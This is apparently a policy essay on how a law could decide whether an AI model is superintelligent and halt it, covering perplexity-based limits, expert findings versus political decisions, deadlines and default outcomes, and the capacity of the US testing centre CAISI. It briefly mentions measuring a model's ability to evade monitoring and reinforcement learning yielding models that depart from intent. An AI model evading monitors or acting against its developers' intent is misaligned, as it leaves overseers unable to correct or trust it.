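In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure that would avoid much of this argument. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He published the company's own figures even though they help its competitors.

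Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers take the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, average this over the text and reverse the sign. The result is the log-perplexity, also known as the pretraining loss, and a lower figure means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

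In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

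Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that people stay in control. The limits would evolve, and the burden of proof would fall on developers, who would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit would be, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. They also gave no standard for deciding when safeguards are sufficient.

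Downes (2026) concluded in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, that it in effect set no limits. That is a little harsh, because Pachocki had named a range to watch and a type of milestone. But the post gave no figure and named no judge, so a developer couldn't breach its limits.

Perplexity is attractive to a deciding body because officials could measure it precisely. They could run K's base model on a sealed collection of text and prove beyond reasonable doubt that its perplexity was below the legal threshold. They would still have to show that the threshold is related to superintelligence.

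Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss reflects only the first stage of training, pretraining. It does not measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems.

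*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) draws partly on OpenAI's figures. It reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi (2026), pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If regulators in 2023 had set a limit just below GPT-4's loss, they would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws relied on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the route to better AI, just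 as companies were turning to other methods. OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the slowdown he described did not last, but his objection to tying a law to one stage of training still holds.

Kaplan also argued that companies could game the measure, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A developer could change its training so that the loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, gave the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give no probability to any word containing that letter. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but catching subtler ones would require reading the training code and data. Even an honest auditor might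 not know whether some changes, such as a switch to a different training objective, count as gaming.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim explained that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so each token is easier to predict and the loss per token looks lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.60, and a simple limit on loss per token might stop only the second. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for. Larsen and colleagues agreed that a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test text, so this objection seems less serious than the others. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proved mathematically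 that even on shared text, a lower loss need not mean a better model.

Kaplan's remaining objection was that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网科技 reported that Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. The objection is plausible, though a law that also limited the finished model's abilities would remove much of the incentive to shift towards reinforcement learning.

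The exchange also cast doubt on training compute, the obvious alternative. Faisal reported that Kaplan repeated a disclosure by his colleague Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. S. 5616, the defunct Senate bill with a threshold of 10^26, would not have covered those models.

Rather than set a single limit, Kaplan proposed tracking loss and three other measures: the finished model's score on something like the Epoch index, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly argued that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as performance. These measures are closer to what worries people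 about K, but they are harder to prove. Even METR, with its access to Anthropic, could estimate the speed-up only within a wide range.

Larsen and colleagues thought a perplexity limit would still be worth having, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. Kaplan observed that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but not an upper one, which suggests how a law could use loss. If K's loss fell below a published figure, the law could presume that K was over the line and leave the developer to disprove this with tests of the finished model. The maker of a model like GPT-4.5 might do that without much trouble. If K's loss stayed above the figure, that would not count in the developer's favor, and officials would still have to test K.

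## Separating the technical finding from the decision to halt

Someone applying the cost rule has to decide how much worse it is to miss a superintelligence than to halt an ordinary model by mistake. More testing of Model K won't settle this, because it is a judgement about values. Many proposals therefore have experts make the technical finding, which covers only what K can do, and have an official who answers to voters decide whether to halt.

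### The science court and the 1983 report

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, later known as the science court, to separate scientific findings from policy decisions. Politicians were getting contradictory advice from scientists and could not tell whether the scientists disagreed about the facts or wanted different policies. In the science court, scientists on each side would argue the disputed facts and cross-examine each other. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the outcome, and they would publish their view of the facts without making recommendations.

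A federal task force led by Kantrowitz refined the plan in 1976, but no government set up a permanent science court. In 1977, the governor of Minnesota offered one to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed on terms. The farmers also wanted to debate whether the line was necessary, which a ruling on its health effects would not have settled.

In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, gave this separation the form that regulators still use. Its report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Assessors ask whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm changes with the dose and how much of the substance people are exposed to, then use the answers to estimate the risk. Managers decide what to do about that risk, considering cost, law and politics.

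The committee wanted agencies to keep the tasks distinct in their reasoning and their documents, but it advised against moving assessment to a separate body. People sometimes cite the report as an argument for two separate institutions anyway. The committee also accepted that assessors make choices that science cannot settle, such as how to estimate the effect of a low dose on people from tests of high doses on animals. It recommended that agencies write guidelines for such choices before a case came up.

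### Value choices in the word "superintelligent"

Wendy Wagner, a law professor, argued in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) that where the scientific evidence runs out, agencies make policy choices but present them as scientific results, sometimes knowingly and sometimes not. They have good reasons to do so, because judges are reluctant to second-guess a technical finding, members of the public without scientists of their own can't easily attack one, and voters are less likely to blame a politician for a number that came from a laboratory. Scientists can estimate, often roughly, how many cancers a given exposure to a chemical will cause, but an official who announces a "safe level" has also decided how many are acceptable, which science can't determine.

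The threshold for superintelligence involves the same kind of choice. Suppose K beats the average working professional in seventeen of its twenty fields, specialists in eleven, and the best human teams in four. Even if all these results are correct, K exceeds human ability in most domains only if the law compares it with professionals or specialists rather than the best teams. No experiment can show which group the law should use. Someone worried about jobs would probably choose the average professional, while someone worried about K defeating the security services would look at the best teams.

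Testers make smaller choices of the same kind. They decide whether to count K's best answer out of a hundred or only its first, and whether to let it spend $10 or $10,000 on each problem. If a panel made these choices in private and then announced that K was superintelligent, the minister would be accepting the panel's view of how much risk the country should take as if it were fact. A panel that disliked the ban could also clear K through choices made in private.

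Wagner's criticism is a good argument against a one-word finding, but a weaker one against the split itself. A panel could publish all three comparisons, with its confidence in each, and let the legislature choose which group of humans counts. Critics could then hold the panel responsible for a bad measurement and the legislature for a bad threshold, and it would be harder for either to blame the other. The experts would still make some value choices, but outsiders could see more of them. Guidelines like those the 1983 committee wanted would also help, because a panel that fixes its testing rules before it sees K's results cannot choose rules to get the answer it wants.

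### Four ways to connect the finding to the halt

Some of the drafts do not separate the finding from the decision. Under ControlAI's draft of the UK bill, the Home Secretary both forms the belief that K is dangerous and issues the emergency direction. A statute that separates the two must specify how far the experts' finding limits the decision-maker.

**The finding triggers the halt automatically.** Congress passed a rule of this type in 1958, the Delaney Clause, which bars regulators from treating a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. An automatic rule leaves ministers no choice, so there is no point in lobbying them. But the experts know that their finding effectively orders the halt, so a panel member who thinks K should keep running has a reason to find that it falls below the threshold. An automatic rule also can't adjust when a correct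 finding matters less than the drafters assumed. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress suspended the ban that year after a public outcry, and scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind the tumours did not apply to people.

**The finding binds the minister only on the facts.** The minister must accept that K beats specialists in eleven fields, but may decide that a month's pause is enough or that K can keep running under guard. American drug law works partly this way, since the health department's scientific and medical findings bind the Attorney General. A minister who let K run would have to defend that choice openly and could not claim the tests were wrong. The weak point is the definition of a fact, because a minister's lawyers would try to reclassify any awkward finding as policy.

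**The politician may ignore the advice.** This arrangement is the easiest to get through a legislature, and the expert board in the Sanders-Casar bill appears to work this way. Such advice, including that board's, carries weight only if the politician has to publish and respond to it.

If evaluators only report their findings and no outside body can order a halt, developers may cooperate more readily and evaluators may be more candid. But the company then decides for itself whether to halt the system.

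For a ban on superintelligence, the best of these options seems to be a finding that binds the minister on the facts, at least for permanent orders. A short automatic pause could come first, so that the AI system is not running while the minister decides whether to order a permanent halt.

### The OpenAI, Anthropic and ARI frameworks

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would report on a model but could not stop it. The blueprint also argues that no single lab should control the pace of AI innovation, and that such choices should be made through democratic processes. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the lab would decide whether to stop K or any other individual model, and elected politicians could respond only by passing a new law.

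OpenAI would presumably answer that CAISI is not ready for more. The blueprint would add to CAISI's duties gradually, as staff and funding arrive and as risks emerge. That is reasonable for a small body, but the blueprint sets no condition under which CAISI would gain the power to block a model. It does call for regular outside assessments of powerful models in internal use and of progress towards recursive self-improvement, and these assessments would at least reach K.

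Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, offered policymakers a range of options instead of a fixed plan. In the most developed one, a government agency could act against a developer only after one of four violations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result
- the evaluator had too little time or access
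- the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the fault, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Under a safeguard that Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. Another optional safeguard would require it to ask a court for a remedy instead of ordering one itself.

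Under this unusual arrangement, officials would choose the remedy, but the developer or a private evaluator would decide whether a risk was "significant", which is largely a value choice. If K's evaluator called the risk moderate and the agency's scientists disagreed, the agency would have no direct ground to act. It would be tempted to argue instead that the evaluator had lacked time or qualifications. That would present a disagreement about risk as a complaint about procedure, which is similar to the tactic Wagner describes.

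The restriction addresses a real danger, since an agency free to act on its own view of risk could punish a company it disliked. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came two days after Anthropic published the framework.

ARI instead treats checking whether a developer follows its published safety framework as a technical matter, which accredited private bodies might eventually help with. It treats judging whether the framework is good enough as a policy decision that the government may never delegate. Each framework would have to state in advance the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If an examiner found that K had met one of these conditions, that would be a factual finding, and the developer would have to stop. This comes close to an automatic trigger, but officials would have made the value choice earlier, when they set the minimum standards.

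Determining compliance would still require judgment, because an examiner would have to interpret terms such as "persistent" deception. If the parties disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI says the developer should halt further development or deployment until they resolve the disagreement.

For dangers not anticipated in any framework, ARI would let senior officials in named offices order an immediate halt. Technical staff would advise them, but the official who gave the order would be responsible for it. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

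### The WHO's mpox decision

The World Health Organization (WHO) has long turned expert advice into formal declarations. Under the International Health Regulations, its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" when an event is extraordinary, puts other countries at risk through international spread, and potentially requires a coordinated international response. The director-general decides after consulting an emergency committee of outside experts, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, which describes the first such declaration.

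In June 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, convened a committee on mpox, then called monkeypox, which was spreading in many countries that had not seen it before. The committee reached a consensus against declaring an emergency, although an informal count had been eleven to three. Within a month, reported cases rose from 3,040 to more than 16,000. When the committee met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Tedros declared an emergency two days later.

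At the press conference (WHO, 2022), a journalist suggested that no director-general had previously declared an emergency under these rules without the committee's recommendation. Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, agreed, but said that Tedros was not going against the committee because it had reached no consensus. Tedros said that the committee only advises, so he would not call the count a vote. He described himself as a tie-breaker, although he had sided with six members against nine.

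According to WHO's meeting report, the members' reasons went well beyond the disease. Supporters of a declaration cited rising case numbers and poorly understood transmission, but also a moral duty towards the gay and bisexual men most affected and the funds a declaration might release. Opponents thought the disease was mild and saw early signs that some outbreaks were levelling off. They also feared that a declaration would increase stigma, especially in countries where homosexuality is a crime, and create unnecessary demand for vaccines.

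The committee had therefore judged at once whether the outbreak met the legal criteria and whether a declaration would do more good than harm. Tedros had a strong claim to overrule it on the likely effects of a declaration, because he answers to WHO's member governments and the committee doesn't. His claim was weaker on whether the outbreak was extraordinary. WHO published only an overall count, not one for each criterion, so outsiders can't tell how far he departed from the experts' technical view.

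EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*, a republished news story, quoted the health policy researcher Clare Wenham, who thought the outbreak had clearly met the legal criteria. She thought the committee's failure to agree showed that the process was inconsistent, and that governments need to trust it to work the same way each time. Tedros had handled an earlier split differently. When the committee divided over COVID-19 in January 2020, he waited a week and declared an emergency only after it agreed.

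Later events gave Tedros's mpox decision some support. PAHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022) reports that in October 2022 the committee agreed by consensus that the outbreak still met the criteria. But members may have found it easier to continue an emergency than to start one. Tedros declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024 on the committee's advice, according to *Public health round-up* (2024).

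A panel on K should vote separately on each technical question and give any views on the consequences of a halt in a separate document. The law would also need tighter limits on overruling the panel. Countries can disregard the recommendations that follow a WHO declaration, so an unnecessary declaration does limited damage, whereas K's developer would have to obey a halt order. A sensible rule might let the minister pause K for a few weeks when the experts are divided, but not clear K once a solid majority has found that it exceeds the threshold, because a minister under pressure from a large company is more likely to err by letting K run.

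### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Elected politicians or a citizens' assembly could make the value choices. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot to reflect the wider population, and they hear evidence and deliberate before reaching a view. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue for a global citizens' assembly independent of both the labs and national governments.

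Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang compare the AI race to a problem in game theory called the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes and those who stayed go hungry. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter chases it only after he stops trusting the others to stay. In the essay, the stag is a shared slowdown and the hare is a temporary lead.

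Cooperation on a slowdown can be fragile. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful slowdown is worth 10 to each developer, a failed one is worth nothing to those who slowed down, and racing is worth 6. A developer should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all its rivals will too. If it has one rival and is 90% confident that the rival will slow down, it should slow down. If it has five such rivals acting independently, the chance that all of them slow down is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so it should race.

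The essay argues that the solution is assurance rather than coercion, and that assurance requires both verification and a witness all sides believe. Outside evaluators can help with verification, but the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. The assembly is meant to be that witness.

In August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* described how to build up to a global assembly. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months. Online groups would then deliberate, and local and national assemblies would feed into a global one. The resulting principles would have the same standing as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners cite. Landemore admitted that the quick consultation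 would be unrepresentative and that the models summarising the answers are not value-neutral.

A citizens' assembly would be badly placed to decide whether K is superintelligent. In the forum post *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argued that diagnosing a technical incident takes speed and specialised knowledge, and may involve information too dangerous to share widely. Assemblies are better suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear, setting the limits of emergency powers in advance, and reviewing afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. That would fit the split between the technical finding and the decision to halt quite well. Without reading test logs, citizens could choose which humans K has to beat, or how many wrongful halts they would accept to avoid missing one superintelligence.

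Politicians would still have to act on the answer. Rentoul (2026), in *Democracy without division*, a sceptical review of Landemore's latest book, credited Irish assemblies with helping politicians overcome inertia on same-sex marriage and abortion. He wrote that President Macron tried to use an assembly in France to get round opposition to fuel taxes, but failed. Irish voters settled both questions in referendums, and nobody can hold a binding global referendum.

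Another difficulty is that the AI race may not be a stag hunt. If President Trump prefers outright victory to a shared slowdown, as his remarks about winning suggest, a more trustworthy witness won't change his decision, because he would race even if he were certain China would hold back.

Public opinion might change a government's decision on whether to halt. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) found five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. A citizens' assembly could turn that unease into a specific demand, but it disbands once it has reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should pay less attention to such temporary groups and more to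 lasting democratic publics. A party or mass movement can remain active until the next election, when a government that ignored the assembly needs votes.

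## Deadlines, and what happens when no decision is made

The officials responsible for deciding whether Model K is superintelligent may never do so, perhaps because they are short of staff, evenly split or afraid of being wrong. In the meantime, K's developer is either allowed to run it or not, so a missed decision also has a legal effect. The default outcome is what the law provides if the officials miss their deadline. A statute with no deadline also has a default, because whatever was lawful before the case opened stays lawful until the officials act.

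Drafters can choose from three defaults. Development can proceed, as it does under most designation schemes. It can stop, as it does for a new drug that the FDA has not yet approved. Or a provisional rule can apply, like the temporary controls that American officials place on some new street drugs while studying them.

If development can continue until a decision is made, K's developer gains from delay. It can answer questions slowly, or hand over two million pages of logs a week before the deadline. It also has a reason to lobby against the deciding body's budget. If development must stop until a decision is made, delay helps rivals whose models have already passed, and officials can avoid being wrong about K by never ruling on it. The developer then wants the regulator to be well funded and to decide quickly, preferably leniently. If a provisional rule applies, the developer's incentives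 depend on the terms. A developer that can do nearly everything it wants with K under temporary conditions will be content to leave them in place for years.

A statute can limit a developer's delaying tactics by starting the review period only when the submission is complete, and pausing it while officials wait for the developer to answer their questions. But officials could then postpone their own deadline indefinitely by continuing to ask questions.

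### The hammers of 1984

Congress once used the default to force an agency to act. In the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, it ordered the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes that companies had been burying or storing in ponds. Congress had little reason to expect the EPA to meet an ordinary deadline. A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that the agency had met only about 14% of its statutory deadlines.

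Congress therefore added hammer clauses, which impose a severe default outcome if an agency misses its deadline. A hard hammer banned putting any waste without a standard into the ground. A soft hammer let a company keep using a landfill or pond that met minimum technical requirements if the company certified that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative.

| Wastes | Deadline | Hammer | What the EPA did |
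|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Hard | Issued standards on time, but postponed some bans because treatment plants were short of capacity |
| The "California list", including certain acids, metals and cyanides | 8 July 1987 | Hard | Issued its rule on time |
| First third of the remaining wastes | 8 August 1988 | Soft | Set standards for some and let the soft hammer fall on the others |
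| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Soft | Again set standards for only some |
| Final third, plus anything left over | 8 May 1990 | Hard | Issued the rule on the day of the deadline |

The EPA met the hard deadlines but left work unfinished at the soft ones. Five deadlines are weak evidence, but the pattern has a good explanation. At the hard deadlines, companies that would normally have fought a new rule needed one, because without it they would have had nowhere to put their waste.

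The EPA also saved time by basing most standards on what the best available treatment could achieve instead of on how dangerous each waste would be once buried, which was much harder to establish. In 1989 a federal appeals court sent the solvents rule back because the agency had not properly explained this choice. An AI regulator facing a hard hammer might similarly ask whether K had exceeded a compute figure instead of whether it was superintelligent.

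### From silence to a positive finding in chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 originally let a company start making a new chemical if the EPA did not act by a deadline. The company had to notify the agency at least 90 days before production began, and the agency could extend that period to 180 days.

The EPA did screen these notices. Only about 15% of them included health or safety test data, so the agency often compared a chemical with similar ones. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals and that the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500. No official had to sign a finding that the others were safe.

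A 2016 amendment, the Lautenberg Act, reversed the default. The EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical before production begins. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may begin production. If it finds a risk, or has too little information to judge, it must impose restrictions. When the agency misses its deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company must still wait for the finding.

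The queue of cases grew to more than 600 by early 2017, about twice its normal size. The EPA reduced it that summer, but the GAO later found that between 2017 and 2022 the agency typically finished fewer than one in ten reviews within 90 days. The EPA often avoided the deadline by having companies agree to suspend the review period, and companies that needed its approval were not in a strong position to refuse.

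Congress had changed the default faster than the EPA could expand its staff. Some chemicals that would once have reached the market with little scrutiny now waited, including some that manufacturers said were safer than the products they would replace. An AI law could likewise delay a model with better safeguards while the older, less safe one stayed in use.

### What deadlines do to the quality of decisions

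The best-known evidence that deadlines can harm decisions comes from American drug approval. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA has agreed to act on most applications within a fixed time. The original targets were six months for priority drugs and twelve months for others, and the agency later cut the twelve-month target to ten. A drug is not approved by default if the FDA misses the target, and the FDA can meet the target by rejecting the application.

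Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined these targets in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) and found that approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks just before the deadlines. The odds that a manufacturer would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

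These estimates were very imprecise because companies withdraw few drugs. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. Three FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they could not confirm the result with the agency's records. The authors revised their data and stood by their conclusion. Reviewers may also settle the easy cases early and leave the doubtful ones until the end, in which case deadline drugs would have more problems even if nobody had rushed.

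In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues used more measures of safety and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines shortened the last stage of deliberation. The link therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain.

The pressure on the FDA came only from a target, and its reviewers were free to say no. A regulator would be under more pressure if it knew K would go into use on Friday unless it acted, and it might issue a poorly supported refusal that a court would overturn. If K stayed off until the regulator decided, its staff could take another month if they needed it, but they could also delay out of timidity.

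Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell studied federal agencies more broadly in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008). They found that statutory deadlines sped up rulemaking only modestly, and that agencies working to a deadline more often issued rules without first taking public comment. Deadlines also shift staff to the tasks that have them, even when a task without one is more important. A deadline for reviewing applications could therefore pull an AI regulator's best testers away from looking for models that nobody had submitted.

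### The time limits in the AI proposals

The OpenAI blueprint that Khan marked up would have Congress set a time limit for each CAISI evaluation, but doesn't suggest how long it should be. If CAISI ran late because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would still have a duty to publish the findings, but there would be little to publish, so a company expecting an unflattering report would be better off if CAISI missed the deadline. The phrase "other constraints" might also cover a delay the developer caused.

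The duty to undergo evaluation would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the blueprint names nobody to certify this. A shortage of money could therefore delay the duty for years and, once it began, excuse developers from it. OpenAI has a fair point that a company shouldn't have to wait indefinitely for an underfunded office, and its blueprint asks Congress to fund CAISI adequately. The default when CAISI misses a deadline also matters less than it would under a ban, because CAISI could not block a release even if it finished the evaluation on time.

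Sanders and Casar took the opposite approach in an early summary of their proposal, which would pause advanced AI development indefinitely until a new regulator is running and has clear rules and review processes. This resembles a hard hammer, and it would give companies that might otherwise fight a regulator a strong reason to help create one. But they would want it to open quickly, even with minimal rules. The president and the Senate, who would have to appoint its leaders, would not suffer directly from the pause, and an opponent of AI in the White House or the Senate could prolong it by leaving posts empty. The summary also doesn't specify who would decide when the rules were clear enough. The proposed permanent ban on superintelligence would not depend on the regulator or its rules.

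The ARI blueprint's default depends on the situation. K stays off while a safeguard is in dispute, but an emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court. If it does, the order continues until the judge rules or a further fixed period ends. A slow court could therefore release K without anyone having found it safe. This is a weakness, but the alternative would let a single official's order stand until the court ruled. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so a deadlock in Congress would end it.

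In ControlAI's draft of the UK bill, the Home Secretary can renew a six-month emergency direction only after reviewing it and giving Parliament reasons. Parliament doesn't vote on renewals, and the draft doesn't limit their number. A suspension notice has no maximum duration. A Home Secretary who could show a likely breach of the law might prefer issuing one ten-year notice to explaining a direction to Parliament twice a year.

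The draft has a more serious problem if the Home Secretary does nothing. It requires regulations listing the precursor skills and accelerants but sets no deadline for making them, although it sets a six-month deadline for the schemes that protect people who report offences. A skill becomes a precursor skill only when the regulations list it. Without the list, the Home Secretary could not issue an emergency direction, and the crime of pursuing an accelerant would cover nothing. A reluctant minister could therefore disable much of the Act, at least until someone persuaded a court to intervene. Only the basic crimes of developing and running a superintelligence would remain fully in force.

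The June executive order has the weakest time limit. If the reviewers have reached no conclusion when their access ends, after at most 30 days, nothing in the order stops the release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Outsiders therefore could not check what the government expected reviewers to finish during their access.

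### Eight models a quarter and five reviews

Suppose developers submit eight models every quarter, and the deciding body has until the end of the quarter to decide on them but can review only five. After a year, it has received 32 models and reviewed 20, leaving 12 without a decision.

Suppose also that the provisional rule allows a developer to test an unreviewed model on sealed machines, but not to release it or use it for research. The body has to check that developers comply. If supervising three unreviewed models takes as much work as one review, the body completes five reviews in the first quarter, four in the second, three in the third and one in the fourth. The number of unreviewed models at the end of each quarter grows from 3 to 7, then 12, then 19.

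| Default | Reviewed in a year | Unreviewed | Position at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development proceeds | 20 | 12 | All 12 are in use and nobody is waiting |
| Development stops | 20 | 12 | All 12 are idle, and the next model waits about seven months for a review to begin |
| Provisional rule, if supervision took no staff | 20 | 12 | All 12 run on sealed machines |
| Provisional rule, with supervision | 13 | 19 | All 19 run on sealed machines, and supervising them will take up the whole staff next quarter |

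If development proceeds, the head of the agency could truthfully report that there was no backlog. But if 2% of submitted models are superintelligent, as in the earlier example, there is about a 22% chance that at least one of the twelve unreviewed models is. The agency could lower that chance by reviewing the five most worrying models each quarter instead of the first five to arrive, but it would have to choose them largely on the developers' descriptions.

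If development stops, nearly all of the twelve idle models will be ordinary. In practice, the queue's growth would probably slow, because developers would withdraw outdated models and submit fewer new ones.

The provisional rule is probably a sensible compromise if the agency has enough staff. Without enough staff, it leads to paralysis, because the agency spends more and more of its time enforcing temporary conditions and makes fewer of the decisions that would end them.

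A default is in effect a decision about an untested system, so the cost rule applies to it. At the same 2% rate, stopping is the better default under the rule once a missed case is about 50 times as bad as a wrongful halt. A delay of a few weeks harms a developer far less than a permanent halt, so this condition is fairly easy to meet while the queue is short, but it becomes harder to meet as the wait gets longer.

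### Whether CAISI could keep up

Eight submissions a quarter is plausible. Between spring and early September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra, the last on the day Sanders announced his bill, as Axios noted. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over the same period. That is six models from two companies in roughly five months. CAISI, which is part of NIST, has also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If all five companies kept up that pace, they would submit nine models a quarter. Some of them release less often, but a law that covered internal models and major updates would add more cases.

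By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST didn't say when the count began. CAISI averaged about eleven a quarter if it did them all after taking that name in June 2025, or about four if the count goes back to the founding of its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in late 2023. Some evaluations covered models already on the market, and CAISI may have evaluated the same model more than once. A ruling on whether K is superintelligent would also require a much broader assessment than a test for national security risks. Five such rulings a quarter would be optimistic for CAISI as it stands.

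The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to a NIST publication of the same name. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the center's funding at about $15 million, including a temporary loan, and estimated the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for roughly 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

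The centre's leadership has also kept changing. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre. On its NIST careers page, the centre describes its teams as small, so their departure would be a considerable loss even if all three kept working on AI.

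IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a limited version of the work the administration has assigned it, and $84 million to do all of it. That work does not include deciding whether a system is superintelligent. In the example, the deciding body would need 60% more reviewing capacity to stop the backlog from growing. To also clear the twelve waiting models over the following year, it would have to complete eleven reviews a quarter, more than twice its original number.

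Congress has been slow to provide the money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that a House bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most a procedural ceiling allowed. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, but it looked unlikely to pass in this Congress.

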